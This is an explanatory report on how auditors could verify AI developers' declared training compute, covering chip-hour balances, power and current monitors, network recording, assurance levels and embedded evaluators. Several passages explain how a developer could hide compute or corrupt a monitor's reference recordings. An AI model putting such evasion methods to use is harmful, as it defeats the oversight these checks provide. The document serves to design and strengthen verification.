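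Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a cheaper design in June 2026. The developer would commit to the model's architecture, starting weights and dataset before training, then publish Merkle hashes of intermediate results as it trained. An auditor would pick steps at random, and the developer would rerun them and prove that sampled values were correct. If 1% of the values were wrong, the chance that 4,605 random checks missed them all would be

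0.99^4,605 ≈ 10^−20.

The proofs would also carry a running total of FLOP, which could not exceed a limit the developer declared in advance. An outside device would have to record network traffic during the run, because otherwise the developer could invent hashes for training that never took place.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the design would add 2–10% to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1 405B, mostly because the chips would have to produce exactly the same result each time they repeated a calculation. Nobody has built the full system. The researchers think a deployable proof of concept is about three years away, and they list 13 open problems. The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several data centres, so it would leave out much of what leading developers now do.

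Another approach is to prove something about the finished model instead of its training. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to a model's weights, the auditor then chooses test data, and the developer proves the model's score on that data. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, and the time doesn't depend on how long training lasted. The proof can't support a compute figure, however, because two models can reach the same score after very different amounts of training.

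## Which outside records can check the developer's logs?

A signed, unaltered log can still be missing work that the developer never entered. To look for missing work, an auditor can calculate how many hours the developer's chips were available and compare that total with the hours recorded in the log, a method called compute accounting. It works best when both figures come partly from records that the developer doesn't control.

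### Balancing a month of chip-hours

The basic equation is

installed chips × hours = declared use + idle time + unexplained remainder

Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100s, and an auditor examines a month of 30 days, or 720 hours.

| | Chip-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Available | 72 million | 100% |
| Declared use | 68 million | 94.4% |
| Idle time | 2.5 million | 3.5% |
| Unexplained remainder | 1.5 million | 2.1% |

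At 40% utilisation, 1.5 million chip-hours are enough for about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A developer could therefore hide a whole run of that size across five such months. The auditor should add up the remainders over the whole period in which the developer could have trained a model, rather than clear each month separately.

A developer can also hide work under the other entries. If the chips listed as idle were training a model, the hidden total would rise to 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP a month, enough to cross the EU threshold in two months.

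Declared use is the largest entry, so a given percentage error matters most there. At 40% utilisation, 68 million chip-hours yield 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP. If the chips actually achieved 44%, the same work would take only 61.8 million chip-hours. The developer could then use the other 6.2 million for almost 10^25 FLOP of undeclared work in a single month without changing the remainder.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out three ways to check a developer's declared jobs. An auditor can calculate how much arithmetic the jobs needed and accept only the chip-hours that an efficient developer would have used. The auditor can also estimate total operations from physical measurements such as power, or check that each chip's physical behaviour fits its declared job.

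The simplest method is to assume a level of efficiency, but this can make an honest developer look suspicious. If the auditor assumes 50% utilisation and the developer achieved 40%, the auditor will accept only 54.4 million of the 68 million declared chip-hours, and the other 13.6 million will look unexplained. An auditor with access to the training logs can avoid much of this problem by checking the step times and asking why slow jobs were slow.

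### Counting the chips

Chipmakers, server makers and shippers have records of what they delivered. Avellar and Grunewald describe how an auditor could follow a random sample of chips through invoices, transport documents and warehouse receipts to the data centre. They rate this as weak evidence on its own, because companies can forge documents or hide ownership, and because many chips pass through distributors and small resellers. Delivery records also include chips that have since failed, gone into storage or been resold.

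A physical count is stronger evidence. Under Avellar and Grunewald's procedure, the company provides a list of serial numbers and a map of the racks before the visit, and inspectors then check a random sample of chips. The defendants in the 2026 Super Micro case allegedly staged replica servers for inspectors, so an auditor should also use cryptographic checks to verify the identities of a sample of running chips.

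Export inspectors mostly worry that chips have left the site. An auditor who suspects that a developer has understated its compute also has to look for chips that aren't in the inventory. To do this, the auditor picks racks on the data centre floor and checks whether their serial numbers are in the inventory. The auditor also needs the building plans to make sure the tour covers every room.

A count is valid only for the day of the visit. If 5,000 chips started work on the 1st of the month but the developer records their start as the 10th, the balance will be short by about 1.1 million chip-hours, almost as much as the unexplained remainder in the example. Delivery dates and the first telemetry from each machine can help establish when the chips started.

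Between visits, the auditor can direct a live video tour and give staff unexpected instructions, which makes it harder to substitute a recorded or AI-generated video. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking for randomly chosen chips to be sent to an inspection office within 24 to 48 hours. Removing these chips should cause little disruption, because data centres already replace faulty ones. At one US supercomputing centre, staff replaced about 0.45% of 1,056 GPUs a year.

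### Leases, invoices and electricity bills

Each outside record can confirm part of the balance, but none covers all of it.

| Record | What it helps to establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase and shipping records | Number and type of chips | Rented chips, and purchases by affiliates |
| Physical count | Chips at one site on one day | Later arrivals, and sites not on the auditor's list |
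| Lease | Location, capacity and start date | Number of chips installed, and leases in another company's name |
| Cloud invoice | Chip-hours rented | What the chips were used for, and chips the developer owns |
| Electricity bill | Rough size and activity of a site | Power generated on site, and small training runs |

An electricity bill can help find large omissions. Suppose a working H100, with its share of the servers, network and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, and an idle one draws 0.4 kilowatts. Electricity use for the month in the example would be about 97 gigawatt-hours if the unexplained chip-hours were idle. An extra 10,000 working chips would add about 10 gigawatt-hours, which should be easy to see.

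The auditor could learn little about the unexplained remainder from the same bill. If those 1.5 million chip-hours were training instead of idle time, electricity use would rise by only about 1.5%. Extra cooling in a warm month could raise it by a similar amount. The auditor also has to look for generators and power cables that bypass the meter.

Separate meters on each server's power supply would be more useful because they could show when its chips were active, which would directly check the 2.5 million idle chip-hours. It is much harder to work out from electricity use how many operations an active chip performed.

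### How much hidden compute can a power meter rule out?

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden work could go undetected by a perfect power meter. If every operation used the same amount of energy, an auditor could find the number of operations by subtracting the chip's overhead and dividing the rest by the energy per operation. But the energy per operation depends on the number format, the data, and the chip's clock speed and voltage, none of which the meter measures.

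On Nvidia's A100 chips, the energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) across several number formats. Even within 16-bit formats, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. An auditor has to allow for the possibility that the declared work used energy at the high end of the range. If it was at the low end, the difference could have powered undeclared work.

Hidden work also needs time on the chip. Let h be the share of the chip's 16-bit capacity that the declared work uses. The most hidden work that the meter can't exclude, as a share of that capacity, is the smaller of these two limits:

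Energy: h × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26

Time: 2 × (1 − h)

In the energy limit, 0.51 is a low estimate of the picojoules needed for one hidden operation, and 0.26 allows for uncertainty about the chip's overhead. The time limit has a factor of two because an A100 can do 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Declaring more work raises the energy limit but lowers the time limit. The two limits are equal, at 1.16, when h is about 0.42.

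In the worst case, the meter can't rule out hidden operations equal to 116% of the chip's capacity in its declared format. This figure may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that every uncertain quantity favours the cheat at once. But in a test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of capacity while using the same total energy as an honest run, so a meter alone is a weak check even if the worst case is impossible.

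More information narrows the bound. Each row below keeps the conditions in the rows above it.

| Added condition | Largest hidden share |
|---|---|
| The auditor has confirmed the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The auditor has re-run the declared work and knows how much energy it needs | 0.34 |
| Hidden operations use at least as much energy as those in two realistic AI workloads | 0.071 |
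| The chip was working throughout, so its overhead falls within a narrower range | 0.059 |

Re-running the work helps this much only if the auditor also knows the original clock speed, and no method of observing it is ready for use. Without the clock speed, the bound stays near 1. The fall to 0.071 also depends on an assumption about the hidden work rather than a measurement. The two workloads used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, about five times the earlier minimum, but Kimpson and colleagues don't claim that all useful work uses that much energy.

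At their 16-bit peak, 100,000 H100s could perform about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP in a month. If the A100 result applied to that whole fleet, even the strongest bound, 0.059, would leave room for 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold. The 41% from the test would leave room for about 10^26 FLOP.

Those fleet figures are only illustrations, because Kimpson and colleagues tested one chip model and did not work out a bound for a whole data centre. They also measured energy with the chips' own counters. An outside meter would probably leave more uncertainty, since its readings would include losses in power conversion and cooling.

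### Recognising undeclared work from electrical current

Changes in a chip's current over time contain information that its total energy use does not. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested whether these changes could reveal undeclared work. Kimpson attached a current probe to the supply of one Nvidia H200 GPU and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, training, inference and other activity.

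The detection program learned only from recordings of the declared work, which was idling and inference, and needed no examples of training. When monitoring, it examined overlapping five-second stretches of current and raised an alarm if at least three of five consecutive stretches looked unlike the declared work.

On the test day, Kimpson hid periods of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, within declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 episodes in the analysis, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

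The false-alarm result is weaker than the detection result. The GPU was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours and ran declared inference for less than half an hour. There were no alarms during that half-hour, but a test that short can't rule out a true rate of up to about six an hour. Even one false alarm per GPU every 8.8 hours would add up to more than 11,000 an hour across 100,000 GPUs. An auditor might be able to ignore isolated alarms, because a large training run should trigger many at once, but Kimpson tested only one GPU.

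The test was also easier than a real audit in other ways. The model had 168 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and the attempts to hide training were not adapted to the monitor. A developer that serves many models would have to provide recordings of many more kinds of declared work.

An alarm means that the GPU did something undeclared, which need not be training. When the GPU ran undeclared software unrelated to AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. This is useful for compute accounting, because any undeclared work belongs in the unexplained remainder until someone identifies it.

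The method depends most on the reference recordings. If they leave out a type of declared work, the monitor may raise constant alarms. When Kimpson left idling out of the recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the declared idle time. Constant alarms make the monitor useless, but the auditor can at least see that something is wrong.

A corrupt reference is more dangerous because the monitor can fail without any sign that something is wrong. If the developer trains a model while the reference is being recorded, the monitor may treat training as normal and miss it later, without raising any alarms on declared work. An innocent mistake can have the same effect. In one test, the recordings used to set the alarm threshold included idling, but those used to define normal activity did not. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on declared work.

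The auditor should therefore watch the reference recordings being made and spread them over several days. Running a known training job can also show whether the monitor still works. Kimpson's faulty monitor flagged 0.17% of such training, while the working one flagged 100%. But a monitor can pass this test and still miss training that looks more like the declared work, so the auditor also needs to test harder examples.

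### Recording network traffic and re-running work

Network traffic can provide another outside record. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose devices that would hash all the traffic entering and leaving a data centre. As with hashed logs, the developer would keep the data and the auditor would receive only the hashes. Computers in a secure facility would later repeat a random sample of the declared work and check that the output matched what was recorded.

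If 0.1% of the network records are false, checking 3,200 at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. But the share of false records doesn't show how much compute is hidden, because a training run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks while sending very little data outside the building. An auditor could confirm almost all the outside traffic and still not know what a tenth of the chips were doing. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their devices would make it harder to get the results of hidden work out of the data centre, but would not directly prevent the work.

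Recording traffic between the chips would reveal more but be more difficult. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* notes that these internal links carry much more data and are sensitive to delays. Recording everything that passes between individual chips might require manufacturers to redesign the hardware around the chips.

An auditor can also re-run part of a declared training job without recording network traffic. The developer provides one checkpoint and the code and data used to reach the next. The auditor repeats the training steps between the two and compares the resulting weights with the developer's. This can confirm how much arithmetic the steps needed, which makes the declared-use entry in the balance more reliable. Re-running 1% of a 10^25 FLOP job would take 1,000 H100s about three days at 40% utilisation.

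Repeating a calculation can give a different result even if the developer is honest, because chips may round numbers differently when they do the same calculation in a different order. Inference can often be repeated exactly if the hardware, software and grouping of requests are the same, so the developer has to save those details. A developer could try to fabricate a training history that passes the check, and researchers are still working on tests to detect this.

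Network recording is not ready for use in audits. Cankaya and colleagues have not built their device, though they expect a small team of engineers could make a demonstration version in a few months. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* is a working draft, and experts are invited to point out its mistakes. An auditor already working inside the developer could start re-running samples much sooner, provided the developer lends the auditor suitable chips or brings the work to a facility that both trust.

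A simpler measure is to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but a slow connection to everything else. These chips could answer customers' requests but would be inefficient for a large training run. They could still generate the attempts at tasks that reinforcement learning uses, so the auditor would have to check what happened to their output.

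### Chips at undeclared sites

Every method so far starts with a list of sites, and the balance can look perfect even if the developer leaves a site out. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s at an undeclared site could perform 10^25 FLOP in 29 days. Better meters at the declared sites would not detect this computation.

Avellar and Grunewald argue that chip inspections should be only one part of a wider system, a lesson they draw from nuclear inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency once relied heavily on inspecting individual facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. It later began to use a broader range of information about each country.

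*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Few companies make advanced AI chips, whereas a developer could spread a training run over many small buildings that are hard to find. An auditor can apply this idea to one company by making a second balance, this time of chips:

chips delivered = installed + in storage + sold or scrapped + missing

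Suppose suppliers report delivering 112,000 H100s to a developer and its affiliates. The auditor finds 100,000 installed and 6,000 in storage, and sees proof that the developer sold or scrapped another 4,000. The remaining 2,000 are less than 2% of the deliveries, but at 40% utilisation they could perform 10^25 FLOP in about five months.

The auditor should get the suppliers' figures directly from the suppliers and needs to ask about every affiliate. Chips bought second-hand or through an unknown company may still be missing from both the suppliers' figures and the developer's records. Satellite images, building permits and orders for cooling equipment can help locate a large site, but they are less useful for finding a few racks in an ordinary data centre.

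Rented chips need a separate search because the developer never took delivery of them. The auditor can look for payments to cloud companies and data centre operators, but these may be small relative to a large developer's spending. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours, which would cost $14 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. That is less than 0.2% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026.

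An ordinary financial audit might not examine a payment that small. A compute auditor should therefore ask for records of all payments to companies that rent out chips, however small. The auditor should also ask the main providers to confirm what they supplied, including compute they gave for free or in exchange for shares, since it may not appear among the payments.

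## How much assurance can an audit of a compute figure give?

After testing the controls and checking the logs against outside records, an auditor uses a standard level of assurance to tell readers how far they can rely on the result. The main international standard for assurance on anything other than past financial accounts is the IAASB's *International Standard on Assurance Engagements (ISAE) 3000 (Revised)* (2022), which could apply to a compute figure.

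### Limited and reasonable assurance

An auditor giving reasonable assurance gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion low, then gives an opinion that the figure is correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk and reports only whether anything they found suggests a material error. ISAE 3000 doesn't set a percentage for either level, and even reasonable assurance is not a guarantee.

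For limited assurance on a compute figure, an auditor might ask how the developer calculated it, repeat the calculation and check that the result is plausible for the number of chips and the length of the run. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would normally also look for unlogged work, test the important controls and get records directly from suppliers. Even for limited assurance, if the auditor finds a warning sign, such as a lease that mentions a cluster missing from the logs, ISAE 3000 requires further work until the auditor can decide whether the figure is materially wrong.

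The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) explains the same two levels for sustainability reports and gives examples of conditions that must be met before the work starts. The company must have used suitable criteria, such as a framework from a recognised organisation, and the auditor must expect to be able to get the evidence. The Commission's guidelines could serve as the criteria for a compute figure in the EU. California's law has no formula, so a developer there would have to write its own counting rules, and the auditor would have to judge whether they were suitable. A developer that had already deleted its telemetry might fail the evidence condition.

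### Opinions on figures, opinions on controls and agreed checks

Suppose a developer declares that it trained a model, Model X, with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Depending on what the developer or regulator asked for, the auditor's conclusion might look like one of these:

| Type of report | Sample conclusion |
|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance on the figure | "In our opinion, the declared total of 5 × 10^25 FLOP for Model X is free from material error under the European Commission's counting rules." |
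| Limited assurance on the figure | "We carried out limited checks. We found nothing that makes us believe the declared total for Model X contains a material error." |
| Reasonable assurance on controls | "In our opinion, the controls over the job scheduler and metering code had a suitable design and worked effectively from January to June 2026." |
| Agreed checks | "We looked up 149 randomly chosen chip-hours. For 147, we found a recorded job or evidence that the chip was idle. For two, we found no telemetry. We give no opinion on the total." |

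An opinion on controls gives no direct assurance about the compute figure. An auditor who finds weak controls may still be able to confirm the figure by testing it directly.

With agreed checks, the client chooses what the auditor does, and readers draw their own conclusions from the findings. This suits a regulator that knows exactly what it wants to check. It is a poor basis for public claims, because a developer could choose only checks it expects to pass and present the results as an audit.

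An auditor can also give different levels of assurance on different parts of a declaration. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) include a sample report that combines reasonable and limited assurance, and another with a qualified conclusion, in which the auditor accepts the information except for a stated problem. A compute auditor might give reasonable assurance on total chip-hours, which suppliers' records can support, but only limited assurance on how the developer divided them between research and customers, because that division depends on labels.

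An auditor might issue a qualified conclusion, accepting the total except for one cluster whose telemetry the developer had deleted. Readers would then need to know the cluster's capacity. If it could have performed only 10^23 FLOP in the period, the exception hardly matters for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. If it could have performed 10^26 FLOP, the conclusion is almost useless for judging whether the developer crossed the threshold.

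### How precise does the figure have to be?

The precision an auditor needs depends on how close the declared figure is to the threshold. If the auditor can establish a model's total compute to within 10% and the declared figure is 0.5 × 10^26 FLOP, the true total is between 0.45 and 0.55 × 10^26, which is clearly below the American threshold of 10^26. If the declared figure is 0.95 × 10^26, the true total could be from about 0.86 to 1.05 × 10^26, and the auditor can't tell which side of the threshold the model is on.

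In practice, auditors rarely know the largest possible error. If 10% is instead a standard error (the typical size of random errors), a model estimated at 0.95 × 10^26 has roughly a 30% chance of being above the threshold. To be 95% confident that a model is below the threshold, the auditor would need an estimate of about 0.86 × 10^26 or less.

A dishonest developer's errors are not random. The table shows how much work a developer would have to leave out if a model's true total was exactly 10^26 FLOP, again assuming H100 chips at 40% utilisation.

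| Declared total | Share of the true total left out | Missing chip-hours | Share of a year's chip-hours on 50,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 × 10^26 | 50% | 35 million | 8% |
| 0.8 × 10^26 | 20% | 14 million | 3.2% |
| 0.95 × 10^26 | 5% | 3.5 million | 0.8% |
| 0.99 × 10^26 | 1% | 0.7 million | 0.16% |

If the missing work ran on chips that the auditor knows about, an auditor who drew 36 random pairs of a chip and an hour would have a 95% chance of finding the gap in the top row. For a declared 0.95 × 10^26, the same chance of finding the gap would require 373 draws.

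A developer could instead declare only that a model took less than 10^26 FLOP, and a rough upper limit may be enough to support that claim. If a model is close to the threshold, the developer may find it cheapest to follow the rules for models above it, because its duties would then no longer depend on the exact figure.

Distance from the threshold helps much less if a developer claims to have no model above it, because a hidden model could still be large. For that claim, the auditor could give only as much assurance as the account of all the developer's chips allowed.

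### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues designed their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of a developer's safety and security practices, but the levels also cover compute records.

| Level | Typical length | Evidence about compute | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | The company's statements about training | Most of what the company's staff tell the auditor |
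| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Compute allocation records and samples of training logs | The samples are representative, and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Years | Detailed logs and compute accounting, with cryptographic evidence of where the records came from | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware attestation and short-notice inspections | Nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography |

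AAL-1 is called "limited assurance", a term ISAE 3000 also uses, but the two levels are not equivalent, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that work at AAL-1 wouldn't count as an audit under some existing standards. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a risk report by Anthropic using non-public evidence from internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. An audit of a compute figure that relied only on that kind of evidence would be at about AAL-1, because all of it comes from the developer.

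At each level, the auditor tests something that an auditor at the level below would assume. An AAL-2 auditor checks the company's statements against its records, but could miss a training run that was never recorded. At AAL-3, continuous monitoring and compute accounting should reveal a large undeclared run, unless someone has tampered with the monitoring or the chips, or several parties are colluding.

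AAL-4 adds tests of the monitoring. Auditors would try to defeat their own checks, take apart sample chips to look for tampering, and use several teams that don't depend on one another. They would also reward whistleblowers who reported compute missing from the accounts. At every lower level, a determined company could corrupt some source of evidence that the auditors don't test, so Brundage and colleagues think only AAL-4 could rule out material deception, though they don't promise an absolute guarantee even then.

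Reasonable assurance under ISAE 3000 falls well short of this. Financial auditors plan their work to find material fraud, but their standards state that a properly planned audit can still miss fraud hidden by forgery or collusion.

An audit of a developer's controls and logs reaches about AAL-2. The auditor tests the records instead of relying on staff to describe them, which is more than AAL-1 requires. But the developer's staff run the systems that produce those records, so the audit still depends on the staff not having planned a deception from the start. Supplier confirmations, a physical count of chips and regular hash deposits would move the audit towards AAL-3, since the auditor could then find a large undeclared run at a known site. Fully reaching AAL-3 would also require continuous monitoring and the authority for the auditor to examine any system.

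Brundage and colleagues are less optimistic about compute. They expect auditors at the lower levels to take claims about compute use largely on trust, because compute accounting is technically difficult. This seems about right for a claim that no hidden training run exists, but too pessimistic for a model trained entirely on rented chips, where the bills put an upper limit on the compute it used.

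Cost shouldn't be a major obstacle at AAL-2. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that an audit would cost $300,000–$600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the higher levels. At $2 per H100-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $140 million, so a $1 million audit would add less than 1%. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026 and thought AAL-3 might be possible from early 2027 if significant investment began soon.

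### What evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI can see

Several outside groups now work inside AI developers, but none has announced an audit of a compute figure. METR has come closest, in a study of how quickly Anthropic's models are improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at the company over 11 weeks, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data, including data on training compute. METR was "confident" that faster growth in training compute had not caused the recent acceleration, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

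Readers have little chance to check that conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster too.

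METR's conclusion also requires less accurate records than a threshold would, because it is about a rate of growth. If Anthropic's figures left out a fifth of its training compute every year, every total would be 20% too low, but the growth rate would still be correct.

Separately, Anthropic has given six METR staff company hardware, office space and access to internal systems similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices, but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what the company considers too commercially sensitive to publish, and presents evaluators' access as the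 alternative. METR may therefore be able to see the records that a compute audit needs.

Some of the restrictions would still limit the audit. According to CNA, model architecture and customer data are off limits, which would rule out the architecture method and make it harder to check work the developer logged as serving customers. The auditor could still use the hardware method but would have nothing independent to compare the result with.

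OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced narrower arrangements with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Does the stated scope cover records of compute use? |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | No |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | No, though it will get samples of checkpoints and of the model's attempts |
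| Transluce | The quality and coverage of tests of model behaviour after training | No |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to monitor and debug training | No |

The scopes come from OpenAI's descriptions, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR's samples might help it estimate the compute of that one run, but would not help it find out whether OpenAI had left other runs out of a declaration.

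OpenAI's rules about talking to staff would be a particular problem for a compute auditor. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves the members of the assessors' teams. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list, and that this kind of work has no standards yet.

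An auditor who can speak only to approved contacts might never meet the engineer who knows about an unlogged cluster. Under the terms thezvi quotes, Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. An auditor of a compute figure would need at least that right, so that readers could see what evidence was missing.

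Lack of time is another problem, though a compute auditor might find it easier to manage. Mother Jones reports that three outside researchers investigating a security incident at OpenAI in 2026 had six days on site and had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output was often wrong or overconfident. The researchers had a large volume of material that required judgement, whereas much of a compute audit consists of matching times and adding up hours, which ordinary scripts can do reliably. The auditor could then spend most of the available time on interviews and disputed labels.

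### Legal powers and duties

The European Commission has the clearest legal power to check a compute figure. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 91 lets it demand a provider's technical documentation, including any compute figure, and any further information it needs to assess compliance, which could include scheduler records. If a provider replies with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

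If the information a provider supplies isn't enough, Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate the model, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do so. The evaluators can request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including its source code. The article doesn't mention entering a data centre to count chips, so the Commission would probably still depend on the provider's records. The Act doesn't require providers to have their compute figures audited before submitting them.

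Illinois will require large frontier developers to have a yearly independent audit from 2028, but the auditor will have no compute figure to test unless the state agency has asked the developer for one. A more basic problem is that only developers above the 10^26 threshold have to hire an auditor, so if a developer wrongly classifies itself as below the threshold, no auditor will be there to find the mistake.

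Financial auditors will start to report on some relevant controls at about the same time. A large newly listed company normally first needs an auditor's opinion on its internal control over financial reporting in its second annual report. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, so unless the rules change, its auditor should first give this opinion in early 2028, with the accounts for 2027. CoreWeave listed in March 2025, so its auditor should first give one in early 2027.

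Like the rest of a financial audit, these opinions will cover only systems that affect the accounts, not the total FLOP for a model.

### Does it matter who pays the auditor?

AI developers currently choose their own evaluators, and sometimes pay them. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for its study of the acceleration, but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. An evaluator that takes no money can still depend on a developer for future access.

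The best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required certain polluting plants to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013), reports a two-year experiment that randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system. Under this system, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

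Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants they audited cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

A developer near a legal threshold would also like an auditor to confirm a figure just below it, so the parallel with compute is close in that respect. But the effect would probably differ in size for compute audits. A large accounting firm has more to lose from a scandal than a small pollution auditor, but an evaluator that loses a leading AI developer as a client may struggle to replace it because there are so few. The experiment also changed several things at once, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement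 came from changing who paid the auditors.

Even established auditors with a strict regulator often gather too little evidence. In its 2024 inspections, the PCAOB found that auditors had not obtained enough evidence for their opinions in 39% of the audits it reviewed. At the four largest US firms, the figure was 20%. These percentages probably exaggerate how common the problem is, since inspectors mostly select riskier audits. A poor audit also doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. But inspectors repeatedly criticize auditors for not properly testing whether company-produced data are complete and accurate, and that testing is the central task in a compute audit.

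Compute auditors have less experience than financial auditors and no regulator to inspect their work. Brundage and colleagues recommend creating such a regulator, modeled on the PCAOB. They also want someone other than the audited company to pay auditors at AAL-3.

Assigning auditors at random would be difficult while so few are qualified, but repeat checks could start immediately. A regulator could pick one month of a training run and have a second auditor recalculate the compute from the original records without seeing the first auditor's result. Such a check could be more precise than those in Gujarat, because a past month's records should stay the same if the developer keeps them, while a plant's emissions might change between two visits.
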